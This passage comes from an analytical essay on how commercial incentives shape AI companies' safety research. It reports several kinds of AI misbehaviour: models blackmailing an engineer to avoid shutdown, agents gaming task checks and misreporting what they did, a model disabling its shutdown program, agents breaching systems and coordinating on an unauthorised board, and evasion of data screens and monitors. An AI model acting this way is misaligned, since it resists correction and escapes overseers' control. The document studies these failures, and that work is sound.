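A related criticism is that the field has come to treat people's preferences as if they were their values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 alignment papers and found that most relied on preferences without defining values. They quote another critic's charge that alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise." However, their sample was likely to produce the finding about preferences, because they chose from papers that cited at least one of four influential works, including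 the 2017 paper on human preferences and the InstructGPT paper. Researchers who had moved away from preference tuning would have been less likely to appear.

### When chatbots became agents

Preference tuning and refusal training were designed for chatbots, but companies now sell agents that carry out tasks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models as agents in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' training against harmful behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats. Anthropic concluded that this training had been enough for chatbots but did not carry over to agents.

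The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, but this reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers also trained the model to advise people facing their own dilemmas. This worked as well as a set of examples 28 times larger and was more likely to help in unfamiliar situations.

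They also found that a company can improve a model's test score without correcting its behaviour more broadly. Anthropic had trained an earlier product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. A company that cared only about its published results might have stopped once the blackmail rate fell.

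Anthropic published the better methods and encouraged rivals to use them, although customers presumably want agents that don't blackmail their staff. It had also given away constitutional AI, another technique with product value. Anthropic still had a head start, because it had been using the methods since Claude Opus 4.5, released about six months before the paper. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

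Cheating here, also called reward hacking, means passing a task's check without properly doing the task. Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. The table gives some of Gray Swan's results from late 2026, including three that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported.

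| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The best results show that developers can make cheating rare, at least in these scenarios. Results vary widely among Google's models, so a company's general attitude to safety can't be the whole explanation. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested sometimes cheated on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% to 14.1% and reports the institute's view that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is. The two sets of tests used different tasks and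 models, so they don't show how much cheating fell between July and December.

These failures give companies a commercial reason to work on alignment. A business can tolerate a chatbot that occasionally flatters its staff more easily than an agent that deletes their files. If real work resembled Gray Swan's scenarios, a cheating rate of 4.1% would spoil about 40 of every 1,000 tasks. Public rankings strengthen the incentive because they let buyers compare models. On this argument, safety work is becoming more profitable as agents take over more work, and research that once protected only outsiders now makes products more valuable.

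The argument is convincing for failures that customers notice. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection by Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents. It classifies 1,566 of them as overeagerness, such as doing more than the user asked, but only 217 as reward hacking. Cheating may be rarer, but it may also be harder to spot, since a successful cheat looks like finished work. Users can't rely on asking the agent either, because *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models tested would not admit what they had done.

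A low score for an agent working alone may also mislead buyers who plan to use agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated when they saw that the teammate's work had been accepted. Companies have a clear incentive to improve the scores customers compare, but much less to look for problems those scores miss.

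## Interpretability, evaluations and threat research as test cases

Customers notice when a chatbot flatters them or an agent deletes their files, but they seldom notice interpretability research, safety evaluations or threat research. Rivals can also use much of this work once it is public. If profit decides which techniques companies fund, all three should get little funding. Interpretability fits that prediction least well, because it accounted for more company papers than anything except human feedback in the count that ended in July 2024.

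### Why companies paid for interpretability

The interests of a few founders explain much of the early spending on interpretability. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traces the work to Chris Olah, who studied the insides of AI models at Google and then OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Anthropic made interpretability central to its plans from the start, and began applying it to language models in 2021, before it had a product to sell.

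Progress was slow at first because most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated concepts. This happens because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers eventually separated many of these concepts with sparse autoencoders, which convert a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into combinations of features from a much larger set, with only a few active at once. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The company's most memorable demonstration, a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, had no obvious commercial use.

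Founders' interests could also explain why companies differ in what they research. Anthropic published most of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, even though OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also selling AI products.

Recruitment may be part of the reason the other two companies funded any, and it would also explain why companies publish the work. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described a better way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. The older method averaged over many positions in a text, including some that added mostly noise, while the new one groups the positions and largely discards the noisy groups. Ayonrinde led the project in Anthropic's fellows programme, and the code and an interactive demonstration are free to use. Programmes like this let a company see how possible recruits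 work before it hires them.

Expected regulation is harder to separate from profit. The law requires lenders to explain some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, and Amodei describes this as a legal barrier to using AI for those decisions. A company that could supply the explanations would both satisfy regulators and gain customers.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially where customers need explanations, and that competitors who disliked this should invest more in interpretability themselves. He was trying to persuade them to do so, which gave him a reason to play up the profits. But Anthropic was also investing in interpretability start-ups, so he probably did expect the field to become valuable. The company might still have continued its interpretability work if he had expected no return.

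### The rocket analogy

In 2024 safety researchers argued online about whether interpretability was popular because it was commercially useful. The argument began with the claim that NASA received so much money because rockets that carry astronauts have a lot in common with rockets that carry warheads. On this view, interpretability had likewise come to dominate alignment research because understanding a model helps engineers make it more capable, but it would not be enough to make AI safe.

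One researcher replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major advance in capabilities that would not have happened anyway. The main counterexample was Hyena, a model design that drew on interpretability findings and processes long texts with less computation. Delaney and colleagues cite the same work as a sign that interpretability can make AI systems more useful. The researcher, who had not studied Hyena closely, doubted that designs of this kind were much good.

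The same researcher thought interpretability was popular because people could make progress on it. Its projects are well defined and give quick feedback, whereas much other work on aligning very advanced AI is vague and demoralising. Company leaders found interpretability far more appealing than philosophy but far less appealing than RLHF. If they had cared mainly about profit, interpretability's lack of product value would have counted against it.

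Another participant agreed that companies did a large share of their safety work for commercial reasons, but doubted that they funded interpretability for those reasons. This participant guessed that direct commercial benefit accounted for less than half of the funding for company staff who work on preventing an AI takeover.

Profit might also influence the field through researchers' careers. Interpretability training teaches skills that well-paid engineering jobs require, so many students choose it, and companies may hope that some of them will later move to product work. Others in the discussion doubted that companies planned this, but accepted that the career prospects could attract students. If they are right, companies have plenty of interpretability researchers to hire without having encouraged them.

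Another suggestion was that interpretability had improved how many engineers think about models, though nobody could point to a single result that proved it. That may be true, but it doesn't support the profit explanation much, because the benefit would go to the whole industry and not just to the companies that funded the research.

The history of spaceflight was also a doubtful guide. Less than half of the Apollo budget went to launch vehicles, and NASA tended to adapt military rockets rather than the military adapting NASA's. One participant thought the United States had funded NASA mainly to impress neutral countries during the Cold War. If so, the closer parallel is a company that funds interpretability for its reputation.

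The person who proposed the analogy still thought interpretability could speed up AI development, but conceded that the field might have grown mainly because its projects were accessible and well defined. Neither side presented budget figures, so both were relying on personal experience and guesses about motives. The researcher who had denied that interpretability was useful for capabilities expected it to become useful as the methods improved. The next two years therefore offer a partial test of what happens when it does.

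### From explaining models to monitoring them

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Instead, it would start from a safety problem and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for that problem.

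The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, with discouraging results. They first measured how accurately the features reproduced a model's activations, but better scores did not show whether the tool was useful. On practical tasks, it was good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods beat it when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to find. The team made it a lower priority.

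An example from Anthropic impressed them more. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers measured how its activations differed between prompts that described a test and prompts that described a real user. They then subtracted that difference while the model worked, which made it less aware of being tested, and it misbehaved about 8% of the time. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda pointed out that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem.

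The team's members said they changed their approach because they thought very powerful AI might arrive soon and wanted to do work that would help in time. More capable models had also made it possible to study problems that had once been hypothetical. None of their stated reasons concerned revenue. Nanda denied that the team now did only applied work, and it still allowed projects driven by curiosity, provided researchers checked after about two weeks whether they were making progress. But an impatient company would also want quick feedback, so commercial pressure could explain the new approach as well as the researchers' own reasons do.

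Some readers thought the team had given up too much. One argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have foreseen how his work would change the world. Nelson made a similar argument to explain why private firms underinvest in basic science. Nanda and colleagues agreed that part of the field should keep doing such research, but thought too many people already preferred it. Another critic, who had left interpretability off a 2021 list of open safety problems, blamed its long popularity on hero worship among safety researchers, which would be a reason for overfunding it unrelated to profit.

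*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the new approach employs only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. But some of its methods are already in products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, small classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe costs very little to run because it reads activations that Gemini computes anyway, whereas checking every request with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

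The researchers also combined a probe with Flash. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, fewer than one request in ten, to Flash. One version did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the difference in accuracy was uncertain. Neither method does much to stop determined attackers who adapt to the defences.

Blocking a cyberattack mostly benefits people who have no connection to Google, but Google benefits from doing it cheaply and without annoying the programmers who pay for Gemini. Legitimate security work can look much like an attack, and the researchers gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests when they set the probes' sensitivity. They published the method as a guide for other developers, but Anthropic researchers had already published similar work, so Google probably gave up only a small lead.

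Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the previous year the team had shifted from a long-term effort to explain neural networks in full to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found it harder to monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also wanted to know why Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

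These are safety reasons, but a company that sells agents also has a commercial interest in finding out why they misbehave. Lindsey says one of the team's aims is to explain the causes clearly to the public, which should also reassure customers.

Anthropic continues to share tools that it uses on its own products. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models as a pair. The first describes activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction, the descriptions become more informative. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Anthropic released the training code and trained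 versions for popular open models.

Investors now see interpretability as a business. Longterm Wiki reports that Goodfire, a start-up that develops interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 and was worth $1.25 billion by February 2026. Its customers include the Japanese internet company Rakuten, which has used Goodfire's methods to detect personal information in messages. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that later in 2026 OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Longterm Wiki puts worldwide spending on interpretability research at $50 million to $100 million a year. If that rough estimate is right, the price would cover at least 50 years of such spending.

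Anthropic funded interpretability research for years before it had much commercial use, and published a great deal of it. This contradicts the claim that companies neglect interpretability because it has little product value. Profit may now influence which kinds of interpretability companies choose, since they moved towards monitoring that takes little compute as monitoring became useful. But that move also followed disappointing results from more ambitious methods. Better evidence of a commercial motive would be a company abandoning a promising line of interpretability research because it had no use in products.

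### Why a company might prefer an easy test

Companies have good reasons to want safety evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that ties their precautions to tests for dangerous abilities, and the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of some general-purpose systems. As Delaney and colleagues point out, evaluators may also have to give a model extra training or tools to see what it can do, and what they learn can help a company build more capable agents.

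However, a company usually wants its model to pass, so it has a reason to make its own tests easy. It may also have innocent reasons for designing them itself, since its staff know technical details that outsiders don't and can fit the tests into their normal work. An outsider who sees only that a company wrote its own tests can't tell which reasons mattered.

Paying an outside evaluator to do the testing doesn't remove the problem, even if everyone is honest. Suppose one evaluator's tests fail one model in ten, and another's fail three in ten. If companies choose whom to pay, the more lenient evaluator will probably win more contracts and hire more staff, without changing any results to please a client. Delaney and colleagues note that financial auditors, whom companies also choose and pay, have sometimes been too lenient.

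It helps that some evaluators have independent funding. Donors fund METR, and the British government funds the AI Security Institute. METR has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models and free computing power. It still depends on the companies for access, so a company that dislikes its findings can refuse to take part next time, unless the law makes audits compulsory. Even so, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic.

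The AI Security Institute has also published findings that were awkward for a developer. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without its usual cyber safeguards, so the incident was also embarrassing for the institute and does not show how the model would behave with the safeguards on.

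Companies don't always prefer the easier test. Anthropic could have advertised Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score, but its researchers worked out why the score was too good and disclosed a worse one. The company also gives away Petri, an auditing tool that outsiders can use to look for faults in any developer's models, including Anthropic's.

Public tests are becoming more useful to companies as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure. Claude repeatedly searched earlier research, proposed methods and data, and trained a model. For each kind of failure, it found a fix that improved the scores without making the model less capable.

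This supports the idea that a trusted early measure attracts work, as surrogate endpoints did in cancer research. If an AI system can search for fixes by itself, a company needs less staff time to use a good benchmark. But each company would still rather someone else paid to develop the benchmark. Cheap training also makes it easier to raise a score without correcting the underlying fault, as happened with Anthropic's earlier training against blackmail.

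The record contradicts the claim that companies neglect evaluations, but the narrower suspicion that they prefer easy ones is untested. Researchers could test it by giving company teams and outside teams the same models, with equal access and time, and comparing how many serious faults each team finds. They could also check whether companies are less likely to work with an evaluator again after a critical report.

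### Threat research since 2024

Threat research can bring a company bad publicity, stricter rules and lawsuits. Delaney and colleagues therefore predicted in 2024 that research on model organisms would remain neglected without outside support, though they thought Anthropic might continue it.

In one exercise at Anthropic, a team deliberately put a fault into a model, and other teams tried to identify it. Amodei reports that several of them succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise gave staff practice at finding faults in the company's own products, so it had some commercial value even though nobody would buy the faulty model.

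In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in fictional workplaces. Models from every developer, including Anthropic, sometimes chose harmful actions, such as blackmail, when these were the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. But because Anthropic tested its rivals' models too, it did not suffer the bad publicity alone. A company can make threat research less damaging to itself in this way.

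In similar work, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, reported in September 2025 that several leading models sometimes took covert actions against their instructions in tests. They also reported a training method that made this much rarer in OpenAI's models. A warning does less damage to a company's reputation when it comes with a partial remedy, so companies might publish this kind of study more readily than one that offers no fix.

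Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a test, sometimes disabled a program that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. Nanda and colleagues read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A company would prefer this explanation to a more alarming one, but the researchers checked it by changing the instructions, so the evidence does not depend on trusting their judgement.

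Anthropic has since published a warning about its own methods. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) tested a safety screen for harmful training data. They told Claude to write data that would pass the screen but make a small research model misaligned, and after enough attempts Claude succeeded. Any company that trains models on AI-written data would want to know this. By publishing it, Anthropic also told rivals and regulators that a common precaution can fail.

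Other reports describe unplanned failures. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An error in another organisation's test environment had let the models reach the internet. In its August account, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *Alignment* page also lists a 9 October report on unintended actions in evaluations and in the company's own use of Claude. Some of these disclosures may have been hard to avoid, because incidents that affect other people's computers are difficult to keep secret.

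Threat research can also serve a company's interests. Evidence that models misbehave strengthens the case for laws the company supports, such as the rules Amodei argued for in his essay, which would make companies disclose their safety practices. A reputation for candour may attract customers who care about safety. But under the claim being tested, these benefits count as a competing explanation, not as profit.

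Anthropic's record contradicts the claim that companies neglect threat research, as Delaney and colleagues thought it might. The claim is largely untested for the other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published some relevant work, but a few studies don't show how much of their research concerns threats. Neither count of company papers settles the question, because one ended in July 2024 and the other did not separate model organisms from other alignment work.

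### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them.

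The break-in could make safety research more profitable by increasing the share of the harm that a company expects to bear. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Suppose a monitoring project costs $1 million and prevents $8 million of harm to outsiders. A company that expected to bear 5% of that harm would save only $400,000, so it would not fund the project unless it expected to bear more than 12.5%.

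The lawsuit could also discourage threat research. If a court used a company's own studies as evidence that an attack was foreseeable, other companies' lawyers might advise looking for fewer problems or writing less down. Companies would then have more reason to buy defences but less reason to investigate what could go wrong.

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, is the most direct sign of a change. The Information reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times during the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. If the breaches led to the talks, they made OpenAI willing to consider spending far more on interpretability.

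OpenAI may have had other reasons for the talks. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Anthropic had also invested in Goodfire, and buying the start-up would have given OpenAI more control over who could use Goodfire's tools. That motive would fit the claim that companies favour techniques they can keep from rivals.

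The break-in can't explain changes that began before it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction seven months earlier, and Lindsey describes a shift over a whole year. Lindsey also says that Anthropic's team had recently put a lot of effort into investigating incidents, but Anthropic had its own incidents to explain.

So no one has tested whether the break-in changed the mix of safety research. The best evidence would be budgets and staff numbers from before and after July, especially from companies whose agents had not caused a serious incident. If only OpenAI spent more on monitoring and investigations, it might just be repairing a fault. If companies without such a fault also spent more, fear of lawsuits or of shared blame would be a more likely explanation.

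Outsiders could also look at what companies publish on multi-agent safety. The break-in involved hundreds of agents acting together, and Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers mainly about multi-agent safety. Companies may now publish more of them simply because teams of agents have become common and easier to study. An increase would be better evidence of changed incentives if it were faster than the increase at universities, whose researchers can experiment with many of the same models but do not face the same lawsuits.

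## Who pays for safety research, and for which kinds

Budgets would be a better test of the claim than papers, because they include work that companies never publish. Google's and Meta's published accounts combine AI with advertising and much else. Anthropic's are more useful because AI is its whole business. On 26 October, before selling shares to the public, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the company's finances and risks to American investors.

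### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, personnel $3.15 billion, and sales, marketing and partnerships $3.17 billion. A chart in Research & Development World puts research and development at $9.74 billion, or 57% of the total. That figure overlaps with the computing and personnel figures, because research needs both.

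None of these figures lists safety spending separately. A safety researcher's salary counts as personnel and her experiments count as computing. Both may also count as research and development, which includes the cost of building the next model. The reported figures are consistent with safety receiving 1% of the research budget, or about $97 million in six months, and also with it receiving 10%, or about $974 million.

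Anthropic could afford more safety research. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. Computing power is scarcer than cash. Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers would supply. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long ones. This spending was the main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A safety team at such a company may find it easier to hire people than to get chips, because chips running the team's experiments can't serve paying customers at the same time.

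The filing does show why Anthropic might fund work that loses money. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors would therefore struggle to force cuts in safety research. But this arrangement does not require the company to spend any particular amount on it.

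Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also thought the trust looked designed for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. A prospectus has to attract investors, so a company might understate its unprofitable commitments there. It may overstate them to regulators and recruits.

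Anthropic's own safety policy requires some of its safety work. In an amendment of 2 November, the company told investors that it might soon meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which brings extra safety requirements. Eight days later it said it had met the definition. Such work could grow even if no customer asked for it, although the company writes the policy and can change it.

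### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic has said publicly that safety research helps its products. When it announced a funding round in September 2025, it listed its alignment and interpretability work among the things that "underpin the performance and reliability of our models." In the headline of *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Fortune credited the company's focus on safety with helping it win over big business. In Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to get AI companies to compete on safety.

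If this is right, interpretability has more product value than its critics assume, and Anthropic's spending on it is weaker evidence against the claim. But a company announcing a funding round has an incentive to describe all its research as useful. Anthropic also began its interpretability work before it had a product. Customers who pay for a reliable model are paying for only part of what safety researchers do, and neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's remark suggests that they want research on model organisms.

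Legal risk gives Anthropic another motive to fund safety research. According to Franzen, the company warned in its S-1 that the limits on liability in its contracts may not hold up, and that a severe AI incident could cost more than the insurance industry can cover. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had also demanded information about product safety. In the small economic model, such risks raise the share of harm that a company expects to bear.

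Some agreements with outside evaluators expose Anthropic to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims. A research budget would leave out that possible cost, so it would understate the financial risk of outside testing.

### Staff and computing power

Figures for safety staff are nearly as hard to find. Nolan reports that Anthropic has grown from a small group of researchers, most of them from the AI safety community, to more than 5,000 employees, but she doesn't say how many work on safety. Former employees told her that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. A safety team that stayed the same size would now be a much smaller share of the company, and even one that grew tenfold might have lost influence.

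Anthropic's S-1 gives a rough idea of what such staff cost. Personnel expenses of $3.15 billion, spread over 5,000 people, come to $630,000 each for six months, or about $1.26 million a year. The true average was probably higher, because Anthropic had fewer employees in the first half of the year. At that rate, 100 safety researchers would cost $126 million a year, excluding computing power. A nonprofit that spent $250,000 on each researcher could employ about 500 for the same money. Comparing spending in dollars therefore exaggerates how much more work the companies do, unless their staff are far more productive.

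Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the AI safety field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance and other non-technical work. Interpretability was one of the larger technical categories. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. His count depended on who he thought belonged to that group.

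OpenAI also made the best-known pledge of computing power for safety research. In July 2023 it set up a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years.

The pledge was smaller than it sounds, because the 20% applied to a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 27 in the fourth, for a total of 40. The team would have had 0.2 units a year, or 0.8 in all, which is 2% of that total.

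OpenAI apparently didn't deliver even that. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to 20%. By then both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

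This fits the claim quite well. The team's research concerned future systems, so it had little immediate product value, and it lost out when computing power was scarce. The reports don't show how OpenAI treated requests for computing power for preference tuning in the same months. If it turned those down too, the problem was a general shortage, which is little evidence of which kinds of safety research OpenAI favours.

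### Who pays outside the companies

Philanthropists were the main outside funders of safety research for years. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and distributes much of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. McAleese estimated that it had spent about $336 million on AI safety by 2023.

Governments began funding safety research later. Britain gave the body that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, mainly to test models and study their risks. The institute now also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers whose backers include companies and charities. A separate British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds the Safeguarded AI programme.

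Companies also fund outside researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with help from philanthropists. OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, paid for a round of superalignment grants. The table shows the size of these programmes and also includes the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that studies how AI systems interact.

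| Programme | Announced size | Main kinds of research |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical proposals | $40 million | 21 areas, including jailbreaks, backdoors, interpretability and deceptive behaviour |
| Alignment Project | £27 million by February 2026 | Alignment, including theory from computer science and economics |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees of safety |
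| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Evaluations, especially for biological and cyber risks |
| OpenAI's superalignment grants, 2023 | $10 million | Supervising stronger models; interpretability |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2021 | $15 million | Multi-agent safety |

At $1.30 to the pound, these come to about $187 million, most of it spread over several years. One per cent of Anthropic's research and development spending at its early 2026 rate would be $195 million a year. The list is far from complete and leaves out the running costs of government institutes. Even so, it seems that a single company could outspend many outside funders with a small part of its budget.

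Company wealth is also beginning to pay for outside work, which makes that work harder to separate from the companies' own. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge, more than ten times the total in the table, for a programme that matches its employees' donations. The charge doesn't show which causes will benefit. But Nolan notes that many early employees came from effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the most neglected dangers, so some of the money will probably go to safety research. Those donors may disagree with their employer about what to fund, but many of them will own shares in it.

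The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion in October 2025 for health research and what it calls AI resilience. It did not say in the announcement how much would go to each. Even a small part of the money could change the balance of outside funding for safety research.

Companies give some of their support as free use of their products. For Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses an Anthropic model to find software flaws, the company promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, as Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*. Credits cost a company less than their face value and encourage recipients to build their work around its model. Adding them to cash grants at face value would overstate how much companies give.

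### Filling gaps or doing the same work

Some of this money clearly goes to areas where companies do little, judging by the company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. Safeguarded AI funds work close to what Delaney and colleagues called safety by design, and the Cooperative AI Foundation supports multi-agent safety. They listed both among the areas that would need outside help.

Coefficient Giving's funding call is harder to classify. It covered jailbreaks and interpretability, which already interest companies, but also backdoors and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned, which are closer to threat research. Outside researchers can publish results that embarrass any developer. They may also study the same topic as a company for a different purpose, such as learning when monitors fail rather than building a cheap one.

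If a nonprofit repeats a company's evaluation and gets the same answer, it adds no new technique but gives the public a better reason to believe the result. That duplication can be worth paying for. It would be wasteful for both to tune the same model to refuse the same requests.

OpenAI's superalignment grants mostly extended the company's own research agenda. Its later contribution to the Alignment Project, of about £5.6 million, gave it less control, because the AI Security Institute runs the fund. This is modest evidence of a company paying for research whose benefits it could not keep to itself, although a good relationship with the British government also has some value to OpenAI.

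Investors' choices fit the claim more closely. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026. Irregular, which tests how models behave in cyberattacks, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025. Those three rounds total $280 million, more than all the grants in the table. Investors profit only if a start-up keeps some of the value it creates, so openly published theory and warnings are poor investments.

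AI developers pay Irregular for its tests, which makes it a partial exception to the idea that nobody can sell threat research. Irregular can sell this research as long as a client wants to know about a danger in private.

Investment totals also depend heavily on which companies count as safety companies. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025. It describes safe superintelligence as its only product. Including it would multiply the total more than tenfold, though much of its money presumably goes to making AI more capable.

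### Does outside money replace company money?

In September 2026, safety researchers debated an argument that some of this outside money achieves very little. According to the argument, a company does safety work until doing more would no longer be profitable. If donors supply some of that work, the company can do less and end up equally safe. For example, if a company wants 10 units of protection against agents that delete files and outsiders provide 4, it does the other 6 itself, and the donors have only saved it the cost of 4 units.

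The advice to donors was to fund ambitious alignment research, methods for verifying international treaties, or political advocacy, rather than research that an AI company might produce anyway within a few months. This didn't imply that past funding had mostly been wasted, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to work on catastrophic risks. The Hugging Face break-in gave them a much stronger reason, so in this view outside funding is now more likely to replace money the companies would have spent themselves.

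The reasoning is sound if outside research is a ready-made substitute for company research and the company would otherwise have done the research itself, but both conditions often fail.

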